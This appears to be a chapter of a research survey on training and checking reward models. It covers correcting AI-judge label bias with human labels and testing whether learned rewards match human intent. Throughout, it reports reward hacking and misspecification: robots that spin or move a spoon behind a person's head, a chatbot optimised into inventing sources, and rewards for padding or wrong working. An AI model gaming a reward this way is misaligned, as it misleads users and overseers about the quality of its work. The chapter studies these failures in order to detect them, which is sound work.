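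The theorem applies only partly to reward training. A reward model learns from pairs in an arbitrary order, so the first response wins half the time, and any judge better than chance exceeds the theorem's accuracy limit. The theorem then puts no ceiling on how much the judge can add to the human labels, but the formula for r still does, at least when estimating an average. A judge must agree with people on about 85% of such pairs before it can double the value of each human label. GPT-4 reached that level of agreement with the experts on MT-Bench.

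Training also offers ways around the ceiling. A reward model can generalise from one pair to similar pairs, whereas the theorem considers only the scores, not the content of the pairs. A developer can also accept a little bias in exchange for less noise, or have people label the pairs where the judge is least reliable.

### From one average to thousands of training steps

A survey involves correcting one average once, whereas training a reward model takes thousands of small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of pairs. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, analyse the noise in a single step and show that the formula has the same form, except that r becomes the correlation between the steps that human and AI labels would each cause on the same pairs.

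At the start, when the reward model gives every pair even odds, that correlation is close to the correlation between the human and judge labels themselves. Later, the model already predicts much of what the two sets of labels have in common, and the correlation between the parts it doesn't predict may be lower. Unless the correlation is perfect, some noise remains that only more human labels per step can remove, which Frankel and colleagues call a variance floor.

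The correction also puts unusual pressure on the pairs that people labelled. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues work this out for image generators in *DeDPO* (2026). They rewrite the debiased loss as an ordinary one with altered labels. Write 1 for a win by the first image and 0 for a loss. When a quarter of all pairs have human labels, the altered label is

$$\text{AI label} + 4 \times (\text{human label} - \text{AI label})$$

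If the AI and the person agree, the label stays the same. If the AI chose the first image and the person chose the second, the label becomes 1 − 4 = −3.

A model can't match a label of −3, because probabilities can't be negative. With an ordinary label of 0, the gradient with respect to the logit shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident that the first image loses. With a label of −3, the gradient is at least 3 at any confidence, so a network large enough to memorise the pair could lower its loss indefinitely. With a hundred AI labels per human label, the corrected labels would be about 25 times as extreme. Giving the AI labels less weight or training for less time limits the risk, but the proof that the loss is unbiased doesn't rule it out.

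The labelling model must also be independent of the human labels used for the correction. If it has trained on those labels, it will reproduce them, and the differences on those examples will shrink to zero, as will the correction. For this reason, Pham and colleagues recommend using an existing vision-language model rather than self-training.

### A quarter of the human labels for images

The main experiment used 5,000 pairs of images with human preferences. It kept the human labels for 1,250 pairs and used Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, to label the other 3,750. Two image generators were then trained with a version of direct preference optimisation. The results were measured with PickScore, an automatic measure of how much people would like an image.

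| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, debiased | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

On this dataset, the debiased mixture did as well as four times as many human labels. The same comparison was much less informative on a second dataset, because Stable Diffusion scored 21.61 there with either 1,250 or 5,000 human labels. No people judged the images. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred the debiased SDXL's images to those of the fully human-trained SDXL in about 57% of 200 comparisons on general preference.

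The AI labels are also unlikely to account for the whole gain. Qwen agreed with people on roughly 80% of a held-out set of pairs. CLIP, an older model that matches images with captions, agreed on about 50%, no better than chance. Yet debiased training with CLIP's labels brought Stable Diffusion to 21.90, almost the same as with Qwen's. Labels with no overall relation to people's choices should add little, so something else in the training, such as the amplified human labels, may have helped. With SDXL, CLIP's labels gave 22.57, which was no better than the human labels alone, as expected.

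Adding more AI labels had the effect the theory predicts. With about 1,200 human labels, increasing the number of AI-labelled pairs from 3,000 to 98,000 barely changed the debiased score (21.91 versus 21.89). The uncorrected mixture's score peaked at 8,000 AI-labelled pairs and then declined.

### Correcting text labels from another source

Human labels often come from an older project in which a different language model wrote the responses. A correction measured on those responses may not suit the new model's responses. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, therefore weight each human-labelled pair by how much more likely the new model is than the old one to write its two responses. A pair counts four times if the new model is twice as likely to write each response, and a quarter as much if it is half as likely. A few pairs with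 large weights can dominate the correction and make it noisy, and no weighting helps with kinds of response that the old model never wrote.

Their bound on the policy's shortfall has one part that shrinks as AI labels accumulate and another that depends on human labels. The second part is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{rate of disagreement}}{n}}$$

Under this bound, halving the judge's rate of disagreement with people helps as much as doubling the number of human labels. Errors in estimating the weights also contribute to the bound.

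To test the method, Xia and colleagues took datasets with trusted labels, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor judge, and restored the correct labels on 20% of the pairs. The table gives the resulting policies' win rates against the starting model on the positive film review task and against reference responses on the other two tasks.

| Task | Both kinds of label, mixed | Both, debiased | Correct labels throughout |
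|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |

The correction undid most of the harm from the bad labels, but that doesn't show that the AI labels reduced the number of human labels needed. Labels with 40% random flips have a correlation of only 0.2 with the originals. When estimating an average, adding such labels makes each correct label as useful as 1.04 correct labels alone. The result may be due almost entirely to the correct 20%, with the correction mainly keeping the other labels from making the policy worse. The experiments didn't include a policy trained on that 20% alone, which would have shown whether this was so.

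Random flips also differ from a judge's systematic bias. A more realistic test used a small Qwen model as the biased judge and a larger one in place of the human. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. Debiasing raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%, while using the larger model's labels for every pair gave 83.7%. The larger model also graded the results.

The same team's second method, DIPO, drops the Bradley–Terry formula and directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses. In theory, it uses human and machine labels as efficiently as any method can. In the summary experiment, it raised the win rate from 66.2% to 71.7%. An existing method that trains on fixed data without correction reached 73.1%, so estimating a preference rate optimally evidently doesn't guarantee the best policy.

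### Accepting a little bias

An unbiased correction can be so noisy that a slightly biased one does better. ABC-Align lets the training software decide how much of the bias to remove at each step. If B is the size of the bias and V is the noise left by the best unbiased correction, the share to remove is

$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + V}$$

and the expected squared error falls from V to aV.

In the example with the long and short answers, the judge is off by 20 points, and 100 human labels leave a typical error of 3.8. The formula gives a = 0.97, so accepting some bias lowers the squared error by only about 3%. With ten human labels, a is 0.74 and the squared error falls by 26%. If the judge were off by only 2 points and the noise from 100 labels stayed the same, a would be 0.22 and the squared error would fall by 78%. Accepting some bias is therefore worthwhile when human labels are scarce and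 the judge is good.

Since nobody knows B or V in advance, the software has to estimate them during training. One version splits each human-labelled batch in half and measures the difference between human and AI labels in each half. A real bias shows up in both halves, while noise usually doesn't.

Judging one step at a time has a drawback, because noise partly cancels over thousands of steps but bias does not. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that this bias persists and offer a variant that gradually removes it.

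ABC-Align was tested on a reward model built from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with only the final scoring layer trained. Of about 78,000 comparisons, 1%, 5% or 10% kept their original labels. Each remaining label had a 5%, 10% or 20% chance of being flipped. With 1% of labels kept and a 20% chance of flipping the rest, held-out accuracy was 64% when training on the kept labels alone, 70% with an unbiased correction, and 77% with ABC-Align.

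A similar test trained a whole language model by direct preference optimisation, with 10% of the teacher's labels flipped. ABC-Align reached 72% accuracy with 5% of the original labels, while ordinary training reached 68% with 30% of them. This cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of more than six, whereas the formula for averages would allow a factor of at most 2.8 at this level of agreement.

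Random flips help explain the difference because the bias they introduce does little harm. If people choose A over B 80% of the time and 20% of labels are flipped, A still wins 68% of the labels. The flips make preferences look weaker without reversing them, so software that accepts this bias still ranks the responses correctly. A judge biased towards longer responses would reverse some preferences, so accepting its bias would do more harm.

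The team did try judges with real biases, using smaller reward models to label the pairs and keeping 5% of the original labels.

| Labelling model | Agreement with original labels | Original labels only | Mixed | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5, half a billion | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
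| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align came first in every row, but two of its results are hard to explain with the theory. It did best with the second-best labelling model, and it gained five points from a scoring layer that had learned nothing. According to its own analysis, using such a layer should give the same performance as using the original labels alone. As with CLIP's labels in the image experiment, part of the improvement must come from something other than information in the AI labels, perhaps a side effect that makes training more stable.

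The method also worked when the policy kept changing. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a program checked the answers to 5% of the prompts and a noisy reward model scored the rest. The policy trained with ABC-Align solved 72.1% of new problems, about two points more than the policy trained with the unbiased correction.

### Correction without human labels

All these methods need trusted labels to measure the judge's error. A developer who already knows the judge's bias might try to correct it without them. For example, if AI judges favour longer answers, the developer could fit the judge's verdicts using a quality score for each answer plus a bonus for length, then discard the bonus.

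*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that we cannot determine the bonus from the judge's verdicts. Suppose the judge picks a long answer over a short one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of one point. Three explanations could account for that gap.

| Quality of the long answer | Quality of the short answer | Bonus for length | Gap in the judge's verdicts |
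|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The long answer is better in the first row, equal in the second and worse in the third, but the judge's verdicts would be the same in all three. Comparing these answers with hundreds of others doesn't help, because a change in the assumed quality of every long answer can offset any change in the bonus. In 48 sets of real verdicts, different bonuses fitted the data equally well to four decimal places, and the largest sets were no more informative than the smallest.

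Software that reports a single answer has therefore relied on an assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to length. Xu and colleagues first tested the correction on answers constructed to make this true. With Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) as the judge, the ranking found 82% of the five best answers with the correction, compared with 50% without it.

On SummEval, a collection of summaries graded by people, longer summaries tended to be better, and the same correction lowered the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4, it lowered the share of the top two answers found from 58% to 52%. GPT-4 itself rewards detail, so the Nectar result shows a mismatch with GPT-4's ranking, not necessarily with people's. In simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold, which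 ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

Xu and colleagues use a few trusted comparisons to decide whether to apply the correction. They apply it only if the corrected ranking agrees with those comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never applied the correction where it would do harm, in 6,000 trials per setting. The trials reused only 60 sets of answers, so the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. But the rule applied the correction in only 34% of the cases where length was misleading with ten comparisons, and in 59% with 40.

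Another solution is to write each answer twice, once tersely and once with empty elaboration, and assume that both versions have the same quality. Any preference between them then measures the bonus for length. This takes no human labels, but a person still has to decide that the extra words are empty.

These experiments ranked answers without training reward models. A reward model can't assign an arbitrary quality score to each answer, because it has to give similar text similar scores. But a large network can easily recognise length, so its quality scores can still include the judge's length bias. Developers need outside information to remove that bias, and human labels are the most direct source.

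### Where to send the people

The debiased loss works with a random sample of human labels, but many of those labels go to pairs that the judge already gets right. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 2% of the easy half of the pairs and 30% of the hard half, and its errors are equally common in both directions. Splitting n human labels evenly between the halves gives the full correction a variance of 0.16/n. Using about 80% of them on the hard half reduces the variance to 0.12/n, so about a quarter fewer human labels give the same precision.

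The two halves must still count equally in the final average. If the software pooled all the human labels, the hard half would count four times as much as the easy half, and the correction would be biased again. A developer also has to predict which pairs are hard. Disagreement among reward models can help identify them, but it doesn't reveal errors the models share.

*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2024) learns from data which pairs people should label and which to leave to an AI judge. The team collected about 10,000 pairs with both human and AI labels and trained reward models on different mixtures of the two. They then fitted a second model to predict how good a reward model would be, based on the kinds of pairs that used human labels. For a new collection of pairs, the software searches for the division with the best predicted result and assigns the pairs accordingly.

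The chosen mixtures produced better reward models than either all-human or all-AI labels. Prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern gained most from human labels, plausibly because an AI judge labels the simplest prompts well enough and people also make many mistakes on the hardest ones. Unlike the debiased loss, this method leaves the AI labels on the remaining pairs uncorrected, so any bias in them stays in the training data.

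*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, July 2025) uses a relatively small set of human-verified preference labels to guide machine labeling on a much larger scale. In the first stage, people verify labels using search engines and other tools. Language models then label similar pairs, with the verified pairs as examples. A reward model trains on the results, and its mistakes on the verified pairs inform the choice of what to label next.

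The second stage runs without people. Reward models trained on the earlier labels check a much larger pool of existing comparisons, and software keeps those that pass. The team trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 26 million curated pairs from the complete pool of 40 million. These models led seven standard benchmarks at the time.

The team's ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, indicated that both careful curation and the number of pairs contributed to the result. That fits the evidence from weighted and debiased training, where adding unchecked AI labels often had little effect or made the model worse.

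However, filtering by agreement is a weaker safeguard than measuring bias. If the reward models used for filtering all tend to score longer answers higher, they will reject some correct labels that favour short answers and keep some wrong labels that favour long ones. Models trained on the 26 million pairs could then learn the same bias. People could label a fresh random sample of the curated pairs, without seeing the existing labels, to measure how often those labels are wrong and in which direction.

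## How can one tell whether the learned reward is still what people meant?

A learned reward is faithful if it ranks the behaviour that training will produce the way people would. Held-out accuracy can mislead because, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out, reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to the policy's own outputs.

In the maze experiment, the policies improved even though held-out accuracy did not. A reward model can also get nearly every held-out pair right and still produce a useless policy. To tell these cases apart, we first need to know which differences between two rewards matter.

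### Differences that do no harm

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues the changes to a reward that don't change the resulting behaviour. The simplest is rescaling. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best.

Another is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for moving to a better position and takes it back for moving away. If Φ gives each state a value, the reward for going from state s to state s′ becomes

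$$R'(s,s') = R(s,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ discounts future reward. Suppose a robot starts 10 metres from its charger, and its true reward is a prize for arriving minus a small cost per second. Let Φ be minus the distance to the charger, and ignore discounting. The robot now gains a point for each metre it approaches and loses one for each metre it retreats. Every route to the charger collects exactly 10 extra points, however much it wanders, so the fastest route is still the best.

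This reward could still fail a test on short clips. In one clip the robot walks from 9 metres away to 5, and in another of the same length it stands still at 1 metre. The true reward is the same for both, but the shaped reward is 4 points higher for the first. Such credit for progress may even help, as Christiano and colleagues suggested of their learned rewards.

Which changes to the reward are harmless depends on how the developer uses it. Best-of-n sampling only needs the right order among the responses to each prompt, so squaring a set of positive scores makes no difference. In reinforcement learning, where actions have uncertain results, squaring can change which action is best. A guaranteed score of 2 is better than an even chance of 0 or 3, which averages 1.5. After squaring, the guaranteed score is 4 but the gamble averages 4.5, so the gamble is better. Even doubling the scores has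 an effect if training subtracts a KL penalty, because it makes the penalty half as strong relative to the reward.

Some changes to the reward keep the same behaviour ranked best but reorder the rest. These changes are safe only if training finds the best behaviour. Skalse and colleagues note that in practice it often doesn't, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of behaviours.

They also work out what an unlimited number of comparisons could reveal. If people answered exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, comparisons of all possible clips would determine the reward for everything that can happen in the training environment. People who never made mistakes would reveal less, because their answers would show only which clip is better, while the rate of mistakes also shows by how much. Neither kind of comparison gives any information about events that were impossible in training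 but can happen where the system is later used.

### A rare mistake that training seeks out

Suppose a chatbot writes three kinds of response. 50% are helpful, 49.9% are unhelpful, and 0.1% invent a convincing source. People would give these responses rewards of 1, 0 and −5 respectively. The reward model has learned the first two rewards correctly but gives responses with an invented source a reward of 4.

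About 0.2% of random pairs contain an invented source, so this mistake lowers the reward model's held-out accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

| Candidates n | Picks with an invented source | Average learned score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.29 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.90 | −2.79 |

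The reward model is the same in every row. With more candidates, at least one is more likely to cite an invented source, and whenever one does, the reward model scores it highest.

Reinforcement learning has the same effect. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. About 3% of its responses contain an invented source at β = 1, compared with 42% at β = 0.5.

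*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a learned reward can have low error on its training data and still lead to a policy with high regret, meaning one that earns much less true reward than the best possible policy. For example, suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and some bad policy only ever does things that make up less than a share ε of the data. If a learned reward gives those things a 1 and is exactly right everywhere else, its average error on the data is below ε, yet no policy scores higher than the bad one. However small an error the developer requires, a learned reward can meet that requirement and still give the highest score to bad behaviour that is rare enough in the data.

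The guarantee returns if the data cover everything. When each kind of behaviour makes up at least a share q of the data, an average error of ε means that the error on any one kind is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{q}$$

In the chatbot example, q is 0.001. The reward model is wrong by 9 points on the invented sources, but its average error is only 0.009. To guarantee an error of at most 1 point on every kind of response, the average would have to be 0.001 or less. Some kinds of text appear once in a billion responses, and no achievable average would be low enough to guarantee that for them.

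This is a worst case. It shows that a low error can't rule out a disastrous policy, but not how often one results.

### Three robots that passed the test

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that reward misidentification happens readily in simulated robot tasks. The robots had to move the end of an arm to a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm.

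Each reward model learned from 52,326 simulated labels. That is exactly the number of pairs that 324 recorded runs can form, so the behaviour was probably much less varied than one would expect from so many labels. The runs came from a skilled policy with different amounts of random movement mixed in. The test used 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
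|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the recorded runs, fast movement was correlated with slightly higher reward, and the reward model had learned that correlation. The model distinguished a folded arm from a successful reach in the test pairs, but none of the runs in those pairs contained such fast spinning.

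The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. In nearly all the recorded runs, the spoon approached from the front, so its position along one axis predicted success as well as its distance from the mouth did. The reward model learned to give a higher reward the further the spoon moved along that axis, even after it had passed the mouth.

All three reward models scored the failing policy above the successful one, so poor training of the policies can't explain the failures. For the reaching task, the failing policy scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4. A person comparing the two robots could have seen at once which was better, but the test set contained no such pair.

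When Tien and colleagues then removed irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of the joints, the reaching robot did much better. Some kinds of label noise made the policies far worse, even though test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. In some cases, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than one with 98.5% that was trained on less data.

EPIC is a distance between rewards designed to ignore rescaling and potential shaping. Measured by EPIC on the recorded runs, rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from clean labels, but they were further away on the behaviour that reinforcement learning later produced. So even a distance that ignores harmless differences can rank rewards wrongly if it is measured on behaviour unlike what the trained policy does.

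More labels don't help if the reward model's input leaves out what matters. When Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the input to the feeding robot's reward model, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

Checking the reward is not quite enough either, since a policy can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. An agent rewarded for collecting the coin can learn to run to the right instead. One could discover this only by moving the coin and watching what the agent does.

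### Benchmarks and the policies they should predict

The robots had simple inputs and small networks, so language models might do better. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024; not the team behind ICM) trained ten reward models from the same language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold reward and each of the other nine as the learned reward, which gave 90 combinations.

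Reward models' accuracy on RewardBench loosely predicted how well the resulting policies would do. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Harder optimisation did almost no damage to some gold rewards but clearly lowered others.

These reward models differed mainly in how many of their labels were randomly wrong. Random errors are mild, and models that had learned different shortcuts might be harder to rank.

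In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026), Li, Fan and colleagues trained reward models for images and text without human preference labels. Software changed a detail in a caption from the web, such as making a red fence blue, and a small scoring layer on a frozen vision-language model learned to prefer the original caption. The team used human labels only to choose which of the frozen model's layers to read.

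Two such scoring layers, trained on different quarters of the same altered captions, scored almost the same on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, a standard test (59.7% and 60.3%), but another benchmark showed that the rewards differed. The first layer scored lower than the second on questions about hallucination (describing things that aren't in the image), at 72.0% against 78.4%, and higher on reasoning questions, at 63.4% against 56.8%.

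Li and colleagues then used their reward models to pick the best of 16 responses. Across captioning and question answering, a reward model's benchmark rank did not predict how much it helped. On one set of hard questions, the 2-billion-parameter reward model beat the 8-billion-parameter one by 3.6 points, though it ranked lower on the benchmark.

Training the reward model on the policy's own mistakes produced better captions. Software checked the policy's responses, and the scoring layer learned to tell correct ones from wrong ones. The share of captions mentioning absent objects fell by 5.1 points compared with the model's default captions. But the new reward model's accuracy on VL-RewardBench was only 61.5%, down from 66.9%, so a developer choosing by that benchmark would have kept the old reward model.

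The same kind of automatic check supplied the training labels and measured the result, so the captions may not have improved in other ways. Each best-of-16 result also comes from a single run. A benchmark score can more obviously mislead when it reflects a preference for response length. On one category of Multimodal RewardBench, the smaller model scored 99.8% and the larger one 18.7%, mainly because one favoured shorter responses and the other longer ones.

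### When the test shares the mistake

If a developer replaces human labels with AI labels and holds some of them out for testing, the test measures how well the reward model agrees with the AI judge, not with people. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs. On the held-out labels, a reward model that copied the judge perfectly would score 100%, while one that copied people's preferences perfectly would score only about 80%.

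| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out AI labels | Accuracy on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| copies the judge | 100% | 80% |
| copies people | 80% | 100% |

The wrong model scores best on the test with AI labels, and a larger test of the same kind would only make that result look more certain. Held-out pseudo-labels have the same problem. If a rule has ranked the dead-end paths of a maze above better ones, the held-out pairs will contain that mistake, and a reward model that has learned the mistake will be marked correct on them.

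A check needs labels whose errors don't come from the process that made the training data. Human labels meet that condition when a machine made the training labels, but less well when other people did. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers usually judge a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people whether they approve of the results. The reward model was also trained on human approval, so the failures of training and testing are correlated. For example, if hurried labellers reward a confident tone, the policy will learn to sound confident and hurried testers will approve of it.

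Testers can judge responses more accurately than the original labellers if they have more time, can look things up, or are trained in the subject. This makes each label more expensive, but a test needs far fewer labels than training the reward model does. Testers should not see the reward model's scores or know which policy produced each response.

### How many human labels a check takes

If a reward model agrees with people on a share p of pairs, a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus w takes about

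$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

labels. At 80% accuracy, an interval of plus or minus 5 points takes about 246. Plus or minus 2 points takes about 1,537, and plus or minus 1 point about 6,147. The number of training labels doesn't appear in the formula, so checking a reward model trained on 26 million machine-labelled pairs takes no more human labels than checking one trained on 10,000.

The formula assumes each label is an independent draw. Ten pairs from one prompt provide less information than ten pairs from different prompts. With ten pairs per prompt, if correctness on pairs from the same prompt has a correlation of 0.1, the number of labels needed rises from 246 to about 467. A separate estimate for each of ten subjects takes ten times as many labels as a single overall one.

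Choosing between two reward models takes fewer human labels. When both pick the same response, they are both right or both wrong, so labeling that pair can't show which model is more accurate. Suppose they disagree on 10% of pairs and one is 2 percentage points more accurate. Measuring that gap to within 2 points takes about 957 pairs, but people need to label only the 96 or so where the models disagree.

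An AI judge can further reduce the number of human labels needed by labelling additional pairs, with the human labels used to correct its bias. But a judge that is no more accurate than the model it checks can at best halve that number.

None of these numbers helps if the pairs come from the wrong behaviour. In the chatbot example, 246 random pairs from the starting policy have only a 39% chance of including even one invented source. If one appeared and the reward model got it wrong, measured accuracy would fall by 0.4 points, too little to notice with an interval of 5 points. But when the policy picks the best of 1,000 candidates, 63% of its responses contain an invented source, so five responses have a 99.3% chance of including at least one that does. Optimisation makes the reward model's worst mistakes more frequent in the policy's responses, so a few labels are enough to find them.

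Wen and colleagues found that testing reward models on responses from the language model about to be trained did not consistently predict the results better than testing them on RewardBench's mixture of responses from many models. The correlation was lower for best-of-n sampling (0.64 versus 0.75) and slightly higher for reinforcement learning (0.65 versus 0.61). This seems at first to contradict the finding above, but the responses were apparently the model's ordinary ones from before optimisation, which would contain few of the mistakes that accumulate during optimisation.

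Another of their results better supports the case for testing on optimised behaviour. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, the most informative test pairs combined a response that the gold reward ranked near the top with one from the middle. For best-of-n sampling, which optimised less strongly, pairs of one middle and one bottom response worked better. In both cases, the best test pairs resembled the choices the reward model would have to make.

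If 246 responses from the optimised policy contain no serious failure, the true rate of serious failures could still be as high as about 1.2%. At that rate, a chatbot with a million conversations a day would have about 12,000 serious failures a day.

### Asking people as optimisation gets stronger

A developer can do this routinely by saving the policy at several points in training, or by running best-of-n sampling with 4, 16, 64 and 256 candidates. At each level of optimisation, people compare the policy's responses with the starting model's, and also compare pairs of the policy's own responses. The first comparison shows whether people still like the results, and the second shows whether the reward model still ranks them correctly. Collecting 246 labels of each kind at four levels takes 1,968 labels in total.

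The second measure will usually fall even if nothing is wrong, because optimised responses tend to be closer in quality, which makes them harder for both people and reward models to compare. The warning sign is a learned score that keeps rising while people's preference for the policy levels off or drops, as in the overoptimisation curves. Because real people are judging the responses here, the developer doesn't need a known gold reward to see this.

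Samples of this size detect only large changes. If true agreement falls from 80% to 70%, the measured drop has a margin of error of about 7.6 points. The result also holds only for the policy and training method that produced the responses. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that nobody knows how much such evaluations depend on choices like the learning algorithm, the network and the amount of computing. After changing the method or training for longer, the developer has to ask people again. Mistakes that the testers don't notice stay hidden at every level.

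### Where reward models disagree

Disagreement between reward models can guide checking as well as training. Comparing their scores takes no human labels, so a developer can do it on every response the policy writes and have people check the disputed ones. For example, if people never labeled a response that cites an invented source, the models may score such a response very differently.

The reward models should start from separately trained language models, as some of Eisenstein and colleagues' did, or learn from different data. Li and colleagues got two different rewards by training on different kinds of altered captions. Scoring the policy's responses with both would have shown a difference that the benchmark did not detect.

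Agreement among reward models proves much less than disagreement does. If three reward models each misjudge 30% of responses and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on 2.7% of responses, but if they share their mistakes, the figure can reach 30%. Reward models for Tien and colleagues' robots would probably share mistakes, because any model for the task would have learned from the recorded runs that contained the misleading patterns.

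### Changing one thing at a time

A more direct way to find a shortcut is to edit a response and see whether its score changes. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) automates this. It trains a language model to suggest why a reward model scored one of two responses higher, for example because it "restates the original equation before solving it". A second language model then adds that feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. The first model learns from which of its explanations pass.

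In one of their examples, the prompt is to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. The reward model gave 4.8 to a step-by-step solution that ends in v = 24 and 2.4 to a bare answer of v = 4. Both are wrong, since v is −1. Removing the steps from the first answer lowered its score by 3.6, and adding steps to the second raised its score by 1.3. The edits show that this reward model gives higher scores for visible working even when the working is wrong.

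With one reward model as the target, 48% of the trained explainer's suggestions passed both tests, one in each direction, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. Some may have passed by luck. An edit with no real effect could still move the score the expected way half the time, so two such edits would both pass about a quarter of the time.

The method used 50 pairs scored by another reward model, built on Mistral, to find six habits that could raise a score without improving the answer. These included padding, restating the user's own details and adding an invented confidence range. Next, He and colleagues wrote these habits into responses that people had rejected and trained the reward model to keep rejecting them. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of such tricks, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from further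 training of any kind. On JudgeBench, a test of general judgement, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 62.2%. A newer reward model that started at 76.9% on RewardHackBench gained only about one point.

The method can only test features that the explainer thinks of. Its edits also stay close to existing responses, so it could miss something like the spinning robot, which was unlike anything in the data. A change in score also doesn't show whether the change was deserved. For example, a confidence range is useful if it is accurate but padding if the chatbot made it up. In these experiments, language models judged which it was and also wrote the edits. A developer could instead show people the original and edited responses side by side. If the score goes up and people see no improvement, the reward model has learned something they didn't mean.
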